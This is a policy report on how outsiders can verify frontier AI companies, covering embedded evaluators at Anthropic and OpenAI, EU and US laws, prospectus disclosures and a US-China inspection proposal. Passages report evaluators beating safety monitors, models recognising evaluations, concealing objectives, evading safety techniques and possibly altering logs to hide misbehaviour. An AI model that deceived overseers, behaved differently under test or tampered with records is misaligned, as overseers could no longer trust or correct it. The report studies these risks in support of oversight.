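| Internal data and staff interviews over eleven weeks | Anthropic, August–October 2026 | Models were improving about twice as fast as before |

The attacks on the monitoring systems probably produced the strongest evidence, although they took far less time than the November assessment. One METR employee did the work at Anthropic, and one each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did it at OpenAI. An evaluator who gets past a monitor has shown that it can be beaten, without relying on the company's claims. Failing to get past it would be much weaker evidence that the monitor works, since a better attacker might succeed.

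None of these projects comes near the highest level. Each covered a limited question for a limited time, and a company that wanted to deceive the evaluators could have withheld some of its records.

### The White House accord and OpenAI's pilots

On September 29, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators and have until December 31 to hire one. This makes outside scrutiny more common, but a company can hire an auditor without giving it anything like an employee's access.

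Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already promised more than that on September 12, when he said independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Ten days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had published seven principles for this work. One would give the company time to fix problems before evaluators published them. That is reasonable for a security flaw that hackers could exploit, but it also delays bad news about the company.

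On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four organisations. Their access is narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether models try to subvert the measures meant to control them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that this looks a lot like contract work.

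Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail about the terms. Its staff will have six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI must approve each person and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce says the access it will have is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

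The committee is a useful addition because someone other than OpenAI's managers will see the evidence, and Transluce can take complaints to it. But it belongs to the foundation's board, so it is still part of the organisation under assessment. The public will learn nothing from the pilot about the internal models, which may be the most dangerous ones.

OpenAI also limits whom the evaluators can talk to. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

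Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, that the field has no standards yet, and that it expects these relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI runs them voluntarily, but says they do not meet Altman's pledge.

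Inspectors under New START could speak to a base's staff only through an escort. That worked well enough for counting warheads, but an evaluator who wants to know what went wrong in a training run depends much more on employees to mention things that the records leave out.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI employees had a recent reason to be careful about such conversations. On October 9, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gave both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

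The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

A company has to be able to punish employees who leak its secrets, or the premise about leaks would fail. But if the company alone decides what counts as a leak, employees can't easily know what is safe to tell an evaluator. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, some of its staff may now tell evaluators less. An agreement that spelled out what employees could tell evaluators, and protected them for sharing it, would reduce this problem.

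### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei's comparison with banks is a good description of where the evaluators work. The largest American banks have government examiners on their premises for much of the year, who see confidential records and talk to staff. But examiners also have legal powers under the National Bank Act to look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Obstructing an examination can be a crime, and the examiners' agencies can fine a bank, order it to stop a practice or remove its executives.

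METR has none of these powers. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not, and calls the comparison with banking regulators a "malicious lie". Gyges points out that Anthropic can throw the evaluators out, whereas a bank can't opt out of legally required oversight.

The accusation of lying seems unfair. Amodei mentioned bank supervisors as a precedent for embedding outsiders and did not say that METR would have their powers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) has since included embedded evaluators in an outline for legislation, which would give them a legal basis. But Gyges is right about the present arrangement. METR can do little more than embarrass Anthropic by publishing, or by saying that the company has cut off its access.

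The power to embarrass a company is useful, but bank examiners mostly lack it because they must keep their findings confidential. Legal powers also don't guarantee that anyone will use them well. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

METR's report on the four companies shows how an evaluator's lack of power can affect its work. Any company could have left the project silently until it approved the release of its private information. METR admits that its need for good relations with companies influenced this rule, as well as smaller decisions such as which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and companies had no right to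 approve the final report. Still, a chemical inspector can record an "uncertainty" without worrying that the plant will refuse the next visit.

### Money, friends and numbers

METR takes no payment from Anthropic but accepts free tokens, the units by which AI companies charge for use of their models. It used most of the tokens it received for the November assessment to analyse data. Gyges argues that tokens worth millions of dollars are hardly different from money. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, but concedes that part of this chain is a guess. METR has other funding, and reported commitments of about $71 million over the six months to August 2026.

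The question of who pays is more pressing for the consultancy Accenture, which became another of Anthropic's evaluators in September. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this work. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in their trusting the models. Anthropic says evaluators should be financially independent of the company they evaluate and own no shares in it, but acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund such evaluations.

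Inspections can work even when the inspected companies fund them, as bank examinations show. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which examines national banks, gets most of its funding from bank fees. Banks must pay these fees regardless of what the examiners find, and they can't hire a more lenient examiner instead. AI companies could pay into a common fund on similar terms, with someone else choosing the evaluators.

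Gyges's most serious objection is that some METR staff are too close to employees of AI companies. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to such employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges says that an accountant with ties as close as some of these would have to withdraw from an audit, and suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly.

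METR's public criticism of Anthropic partly answers the concern about conflicts of interest. METR said in May that Anthropic's report had not adequately supported its conclusions, and in November that the company might have passed a warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please its friends would probably not have made either statement. But readers can't tell from published criticism what METR chose to leave out, and a review of conflicts of interest would be cheap compared with the sums involved.

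Outside evaluators are also outnumbered. METR told the press that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and Gyges doubts that METR could even record what the company is doing. The three-week attacks on monitoring systems show that one or two skilled people can find important faults, but such attacks can't establish that no others exist. Anthropic is adding evaluators, including SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. More people could examine more of the company's work, but the company would also have to worry about more of its secrets getting out.

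### Models that suspect a test

Even a large and independent team would have trouble deciding what to measure, whereas the inspectors at Votkinsk knew they were looking for a difference of 20 centimetres. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. AI companies don't usually make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a safety test only because it learned in training to pass tests of that kind.

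Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test, a problem inspectors don't face when measuring a missile. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This doesn't mean that the model changed its behaviour each time, but earlier work by Apollo Research and OpenAI has shown that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight can affect what they do.

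This is a good reason to put evaluators inside the company, where they can read records of what the model did during training and in everyday use by employees, in settings that may have looked less like tests. From outside, they can usually do little except run more tests. Apollo plans to look for attempts at subversion in OpenAI's internal use of its models, and METR's work on the large training run will cover failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.

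However, the records have to be accurate, and a company's AI systems, not just its staff, may be able to alter them. METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour. If that happened, an evaluator might read every log an honest company had and still miss what its agents had done. METR urged companies to protect their monitoring tools as they would any critical security system.

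## Disclosure and access required by law in Europe and the United States

METR can work inside Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it, but governments can require access by law. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand documents from AI companies, test their models and order them to withdraw a model. American laws require much less. California makes the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, New York has passed a similar law, and federal securities law makes publicly traded companies disclose their finances.

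### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies that offer them in the EU must generally keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data. The makers of the most powerful models, normally those that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as large-scale cyberattacks, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. For the first year the European Commission could not enforce them, and its AI Office instead held what the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with the companies.

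The official texts, including the European Commission's *Article 91* on documents and its *Article 92* on evaluations, now give the AI Office a series of stronger powers. Suppose it suspects that a company never properly tested whether a new model could help hackers. It could proceed like this:

1. It asks for the company's technical documents, test results and anything else it needs to judge whether the company is complying. It must explain the purpose of the request and set a deadline.
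2. If the documents don't settle the matter, it evaluates the model or appoints independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its scientific panel.
3. For the evaluation, it can demand access through an API, the interface that lets other software use the model, or by other technical means, including access to source code.
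4. If it finds a serious problem, it can tell the company to follow the rules, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. It can fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Refusing access or giving a misleading answer can also lead to a fine.

A company can't refuse a valid request just because the answer contains a trade secret. It has to rely on the officials to keep the secret, as a chemical company relies on the OPCW. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality* reproduces the EU AI Act's confidentiality rule, which covers trade secrets and source code and binds everyone who helps apply the act, including outside experts. The rule has exceptions for journalists and for people who reveal a secret to expose wrongdoing in the public interest.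 Officials may ask only for what they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it.

A company could still argue in court that a request went too far. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a 2024 competition case in which Germany's Federal Supreme Court allowed the disclosure of trade secrets only if it was "suitable, necessary, and appropriate". The court weighed the investigators' needs against the company's right to confidentiality.

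The Commission's competition officials can search a company's offices without warning, but these articles of the AI Act give the AI Office no explicit right to do so. The AI Office mostly has to trust the company to provide the right model and complete files, though the company can be fined if it doesn't. Detailed rules could narrow this gap. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that a draft covered the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission has since issued rules on evaluations and fines.

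### The first European requests

In July 2026, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Those rules will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The package also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Enforcement against the makers of general-purpose models still began on August 2.

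Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. The makers of the most powerful models got extra questions about systemic risk. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission can put pressure on any company that wants European customers, wherever it has its headquarters, though a company could avoid this by leaving the European market.

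The requests came weeks after the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to get their advanced models under control and said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" them in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

By early December, the Commission did not appear to have announced an evaluation, a demand for source code or a fine. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the Commission's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. That may be true of the law as written, but so far the Commission is known only to have sent out questionnaires. Nobody knows what would happen if a large American company refused to hand over its source code.

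### What California requires

California's law, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It replaced a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Lawmakers dropped much of the verification. For example, SB 53 does not require the annual outside audits that the vetoed bill would have required, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

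SB 53 covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and address catastrophic risks, protect unreleased models from theft and use outside assessors. The law counts a single incident as a catastrophe if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These developers must follow their own frameworks and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and their reasons for the change.

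A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and any third-party involvement when it releases a new frontier model, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally. The internal-use summaries are useful because a company's most capable models may spend months in internal use before anyone outside can test them.

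Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is fairly narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if someone is hurt or killed as a result. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A group of AI agents could therefore break into another company's computers without their developer having to tell California.

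SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger or breaking the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The law does not cover reports to outside evaluators, so it would not protect an OpenAI researcher who took the same concern to METR.

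Companies can redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A developer that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek.

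### The Carnegie report and other American laws

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53 and similar laws. It finds that risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed have since become documented problems. Models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The guide treats SB 53 mainly as a way to collect evidence for later laws. It recommends that California increase the number of people who can evaluate models, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

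SB 53 lets the attorney general investigate a suspected violation, but it gives no agency a routine right to test a model or visit a company. Singer and colleagues also describe the law as empowering government bodies to verify what companies claim, which seems to overstate those powers. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that without outside verification the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

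California's legislature tried to address this in 2026 by passing SB 813, which would have the state certify independent organisations to test frontier models by January 2028, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Finding independent people may be difficult. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Testing is also expensive. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free.

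New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53 but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher penalties for repeated violations. It also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enforcement against frontier developers begins | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
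| Explicit government power to test models | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Congress has not passed a comparable law. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and set penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. That month's White House accord included a promise to hire outside auditors, but the promise was voluntary.

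In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Anthropic supported the laws in California and New York and another in Illinois, but that transparency is no longer enough. He wants the federal government to require outside testing for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He also wants it to be able to block models that fail. Such a law would bind Anthropic's American competitors too, so Anthropic would not bear the costs of inspection alone.

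### What Anthropic told its investors

Outsiders can already learn a good deal about computing from ordinary financial disclosure. In October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, which American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. The November 10 version lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion of this is due in the year after September 30, 2026.

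An earlier version listed $895.4 billion in commitments, of which $213.8 billion was conditional or could be cancelled, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). It also named large suppliers, including Google (at least $121.3 billion) and Amazon (at least $110 billion). An inspector could use the list to decide which data centres to ask about.

Outsiders can also check some of these figures against suppliers' filings, much as inspectors at a chemical plant compare invoices with delivery notes. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, traces one deal to SpaceX's prospectus, which records payments of $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two clusters of data centres. Another deal, a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, appears in a filing by the data centre company TeraWulf. But this method misses some contracts. A $6.8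 billion deal with the cloud company CoreWeave appears in a press release but not in any of CoreWeave's securities filings.

The Kentucky lease is enough to estimate roughly how much training Anthropic could do there. If each chip, with its cooling and networking, draws 2 kilowatts and performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the site could run about 200,000 chips and reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about six days. The lease doesn't show whether Anthropic will use the site for training.

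Investors can rely on these figures more than on a press release because false ones can lead to lawsuits and criminal charges. Once the filing has taken effect, section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who buy the shares sue if it misstated something important or misleadingly left it out. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, though wilfully lying in the filing is also a crime. Directors and the banks selling the shares can be liable too, unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care, so they have reason to question the company's figures.

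The same law explains why a prospectus contains little about how models behave. A company has to disclose what matters to investors, and broad warnings help protect it if something goes wrong later. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, criticizes the filing for counting the harm AI could do to shareholders but not to everyone else. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic warns that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The admission is alarming, but an inspector would need to know which models did this, in which tests and how often.

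Companies sometimes give more specific warnings because they fear leaving something out. *Anthropic更新招股书* (Lü, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the November 2 version of Anthropic's prospectus added a risk. Anthropic expected that it might soon reach the threshold in its safety policy at which AI progresses twice as fast as it did between 2018 and 2024. The company said it had not found that any existing model had reached this threshold.

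### Whether the penalties are large enough

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At that rate, it takes in $1 million, the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53, in less than eight minutes. The Senate bill's penalty of $250,000 a day would be about 0.14% of its daily revenue. A company that expected a safety test to delay a release by a week might find it cheaper to break the law.

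The EU act bases its 3% fine on turnover in the previous financial year, which makes the fine less serious than it looks for a fast-growing company. Lü gives Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 as $33.2 billion, up 1,206% on a year earlier. Three per cent of that is about $1 billion, while 3% of revenue for the same months of 2025 is only about $76 million.

The Commission's power to order a model's withdrawal is probably a better deterrent than the fine, because the company would lose its European sales for as long as the order lasted. But withdrawal would also hurt European businesses that depend on the model, so the Commission might hesitate to order it. In the United States, shareholders' lawsuits could cost a company far more than SB 53's penalties, but only if it had misled investors. The premise that fines and liability can change a company's behavior therefore holds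 better for EU law and financial disclosure than for the state safety laws.

Penalties can also encourage companies to write less down. SB 53 punishes a company for breaking its own framework, so companies are safer promising little. According to Chakravorti, Anthropic warns investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". An internal memo that describes a model's dangers in detail creates the same risk.

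Lawmakers can partly fix this by specifying what companies must record, as the EU does for technical documentation. Destroying or falsifying records to obstruct a US federal investigation is already a serious crime, but that does not help inspectors if nobody wrote the memo they need. Inspectors would do better to rely on records that engineers need for their own work than on frank memos about risk, which a company can manage without. For example, a company can hardly run a large training project without logs that show when and why chips failed.

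Trade secret claims are a harder problem because safety information often has commercial value. A test that shows how a model learned to deceive its developer may also reveal how the company trained the model. Under SB 53, the company makes the redactions itself, and readers see only its explanation for them. In Europe, the company must give the information to the AI Office, which keeps it confidential. This is better for verification because someone outside the company sees the evidence, although the public still has to rely on the regulator's interpretation.

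### When American inspectors need a warrant

Any federal or state law sending inspectors into AI companies would have to comply with the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and protects businesses as well as homes. In the leading case, *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an Idaho electrical and plumbing business had turned away a federal workplace safety inspector who had no warrant. Congress had authorised such inspections, but the Supreme Court held that the inspector needed the owner's consent or a warrant.

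The Court also made these warrants fairly easy to get. The government can get one by showing that it chose the business under a neutral plan, based for example on its industry and the time since its last inspection. It doesn't need evidence that the business has broken the law. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the company, so inspectors can still arrive unannounced. Congress took much the same approach when it opened chemical plants to international inspectors.

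Closely regulated industries are an exception to the warrant requirement. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court let police inspect a junkyard for stolen car parts without a warrant. It set three conditions: the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, surprise inspections must be necessary, and the law must limit them enough to take the place of a warrant. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court refused to extend the exception to hotels. It had recognised only four such industries in 45 years: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. States have regulated hotels for much longer than they have regulated AI, so AI companies are unlikely to qualify soon.

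*Patel* also dealt with records. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, and punished owners who refused. The Court held that the city could not punish owners without first giving them a chance to challenge the demand before a neutral decision-maker. An AI company would probably have the same right if an agency demanded its training logs without a warrant. A challenge could cause delay, but a law could require the company to preserve the logs until the dispute was over.

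Congress could go further by requiring a licence to train the largest models and making inspection a condition of that licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already licenses nuclear power plants this way, and it stations its own inspectors at every operating plant, where they can watch the work and examine records every day.

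## The proposal to let American and Chinese inspectors into each other's AI companies

In August 2026, Choussat and Khoja, researchers at the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, proposed that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's frontier AI companies to check that both countries were keeping to an agreed slowdown. Their plan, called whole-lab inspection, relies on an exchange because Congress could station inspectors inside OpenAI but has no power to station them inside DeepSeek.

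### What the inspectors could see and check

The inspectors could work alongside staff in offices and data centres, question them about their projects and examine the hardware by hand. They could also read, but not change, a company's internal messages, work logs, code and records of what its chips were doing. Choussat and Khoja compare this access to a chief information security officer's, but without the power to operate anything. METR's evaluators have somewhat similar access at Anthropic, but they don't report to a rival government.

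Suppose the two governments ban AI agents from designing new models without human direction. An American inspector in Shenzhen might list the week's computing jobs, start with the ones that used the most chips, and read the code and messages about each. If a job labelled as a customer service test turned out to be comparing ways to train a new model, the inspector could question the engineer who submitted it.

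Choussat and Khoja suggest several rules that inspectors could check in this way. The last column of the table adds a way a company might get round each rule. Post-training is the later stage of training, in which a company might teach a general model to write software or answer medical questions.

| Rule | How inspectors could check it | How a company might get round it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI research by agents working on their own | Review the jobs that use the most compute | Split the research into many small jobs |
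| A limit on how long agents work without a human | Compare start and end times in the logs | String short sessions together |
| No agent may start a training run or approve a release | Check who approved each one | Have employees approve agents' requests without reading them |
| Post-training only for permitted purposes, such as medicine or safety | Look at the training data and test the model before and after | Hide useful general skills in the permitted data |
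| Some data centres may only run finished models | Examine the hardware and the jobs | Use the models' answers as training data somewhere else |

Inspectors would be best at catching large training runs. A big run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and employees have to schedule it and fix it when chips fail. Choussat and Khoja liken hiding one to getting a plane off a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison seems fair as long as inspectors know where all the data centers are.

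Rules about a model's abilities would cause more disputes. METR's estimates of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving varied widely depending on the method. If a treaty limited models to improving at most 1.5 times as fast as before, two governments could look at the same data and disagree about whether a company had broken the limit.

Inspectors would also have far more material than people could read. Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors could direct AI agents, either the company's own or trusted outside ones, to search it for possible violations. But an American company would be very unlikely to let a Chinese model read its code, and Chinese inspectors would have little reason to trust Claude to report violations by Anthropic.

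Still, Choussat and Khoja are probably right that the plan could start without any new invention. The companies already keep the records, and giving someone permission to read them is easy. The difficulty is what a rival government could do with the records.

### Whether theft has already given the secrets away

Choussat and Khoja answer the worry about confidentiality by arguing that the secrets are not safe now. Their reasoning goes like this:

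1. Information already moves freely within and between AI companies, because employees change jobs, publish research and post breakthroughs on the company's Slack.
2. Even a company that stopped this would struggle to keep out state spies, who can bribe or coerce employees, hack its networks or plant spyware in its hardware.
3. A country that raced ahead would therefore soon lose its secrets, and its rival would catch up in methods.
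4. So letting in the rival's inspectors would not change much.

Many in Washington worry about such losses. In June, witnesses told a congressional committee that decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, though others warned against broad anti-China measures (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Next Web reported that the six included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The agencies also recommended defences that could affect businesses' access to American models (Abdullahi, 2026, *US Accuses Six Chinese AI Firms of Distilling Frontier Models*).

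Distillation is weak support for the argument from theft, however. A company can distil a model by asking it a huge number of questions through its public interface, without seeing its weights, code or training logs. If Chinese companies could easily steal all of those, they would have less need to distil. Distillation is also a common technique and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

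The companies' secrets have probably leaked only in part. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that most or all frontier companies in both countries already understand the industry's general technical trends, such as how a model's abilities grow with computing power. But they may not know one another's particular methods. An inspector would learn from a company's code which methods it uses, and from its logs which ones it tried and abandoned. A competitor with that information could avoid paying to repeat the failures.

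Inspection would also reveal a company's secrets to a rival faster than theft does. Suppose a company develops ten new training methods, each of which gives it an advantage for a year. Spies get six of them, five months late on average, so the rival can use six methods for seven months each, or 42 method-months. Inspectors see all ten after a month, so the rival can use ten methods for 11 months each, or 110 method-months. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a company that already loses many of its secrets to spies could lose more than twice as much by admitting inspectors.

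In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also assume that a good deal leaks. They argue that if the United States slowed its own companies, China would slow too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. This is consistent with Choussat and Khoja's view that the companies leak. But it also implies that American companies still have something worth taking, and that China would get less of it if those companies stopped producing it or protected it better.

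Companies can also improve their security. A company that has spent heavily to keep out Chinese spies would get less for its money if the government then admitted Chinese inspectors. The argument from theft is therefore most persuasive to the companies with the worst security, and it weakens as their security improves.

Even two American companies have been slow to give each other access. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Choussat and Khoja credit Hendrycks with suggesting whole-lab inspection. The deal could have failed for many reasons, but testing a public model reveals far less than whole-lab inspection, in which inspectors would read all of a company's messages and code.

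### How a company's secret becomes a state's secret

METR's staff promise to keep any training methods they learn at Anthropic confidential, and Anthropic can hold them to that. A Chinese inspector who learned the same methods would be working for a government that wants Chinese AI to catch up, and China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges citizens to help the state's intelligence work. American inspectors in China would report to Washington and could not be expected to forget what they had seen. A leak to a rival government could affect the military balance as well as the company's sales.

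During a slowdown, a rival could not openly use a copied method for a banned training run. But if the agreement collapsed, each country would resume the race with everything its inspectors had learned. The United States would probably lose more. American companies have the strongest models, and several leading Chinese companies already publish their models' weights, so American inspectors would learn less that was new.

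Inspectors would also learn how to attack the companies, because they would see what a security chief sees, including which systems are poorly defended. Choussat and Khoja say that if one country refused or later revoked access, the other could still slow it down through export controls or sabotage, for example by poisoning its training data or attacking its chips with malware. An inspector's knowledge of a company's network would be very useful for sabotage, so a government that expected the agreement to end that way would have a strong reason not to let inspectors in.

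Export law already treats some of this information as sensitive. Under the American rule on "deemed exports", showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the company needs a licence if it would need one to send the same material to that person's home country. Upadhyay (2026), in an alert from the law firm Buchalter, warns that routine access at work can be enough. So if Anthropic's code included controlled technology, the company might need a licence before showing it to a Chinese inspector in San Francisco.

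It isn't always clear which AI technology US export rules cover. In January 2025 the government introduced controls on the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. That May it announced that it would not enforce certain requirements of that rule, according to Mondaq. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a later rule, which took effect on November 19 and requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China.

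China is moving in the same direction. On October 16, its commerce ministry announced that exporters would have to register 40 more products in advance, in fields including AI, biotechnology and solar power, according to Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies*. The ministry would then know about these exports before they leave the country.

Neither country's export rules would rule out a treaty, because the governments that wrote them could exempt inspectors. Congress passed a law to admit chemical weapons inspectors to American plants, and it could do the same for AI. But the rules show that both governments want to monitor the AI technology that goes abroad, and that the United States wants to keep some of it from China. The claim that AI companies guard only trade secrets is therefore not true when the inspector is foreign.

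### Checking records without reading them

The main alternative is to have computers check the companies' records and give the other country only the result. In a design Harack describes, the company being checked commits to its records by giving the other side a cryptographic fingerprint of them, and later brings the records to a secure data centre that both sides oversee. Engineers are also testing recomputation, in which someone repeats part of a calculation to see whether it gives the declared result.

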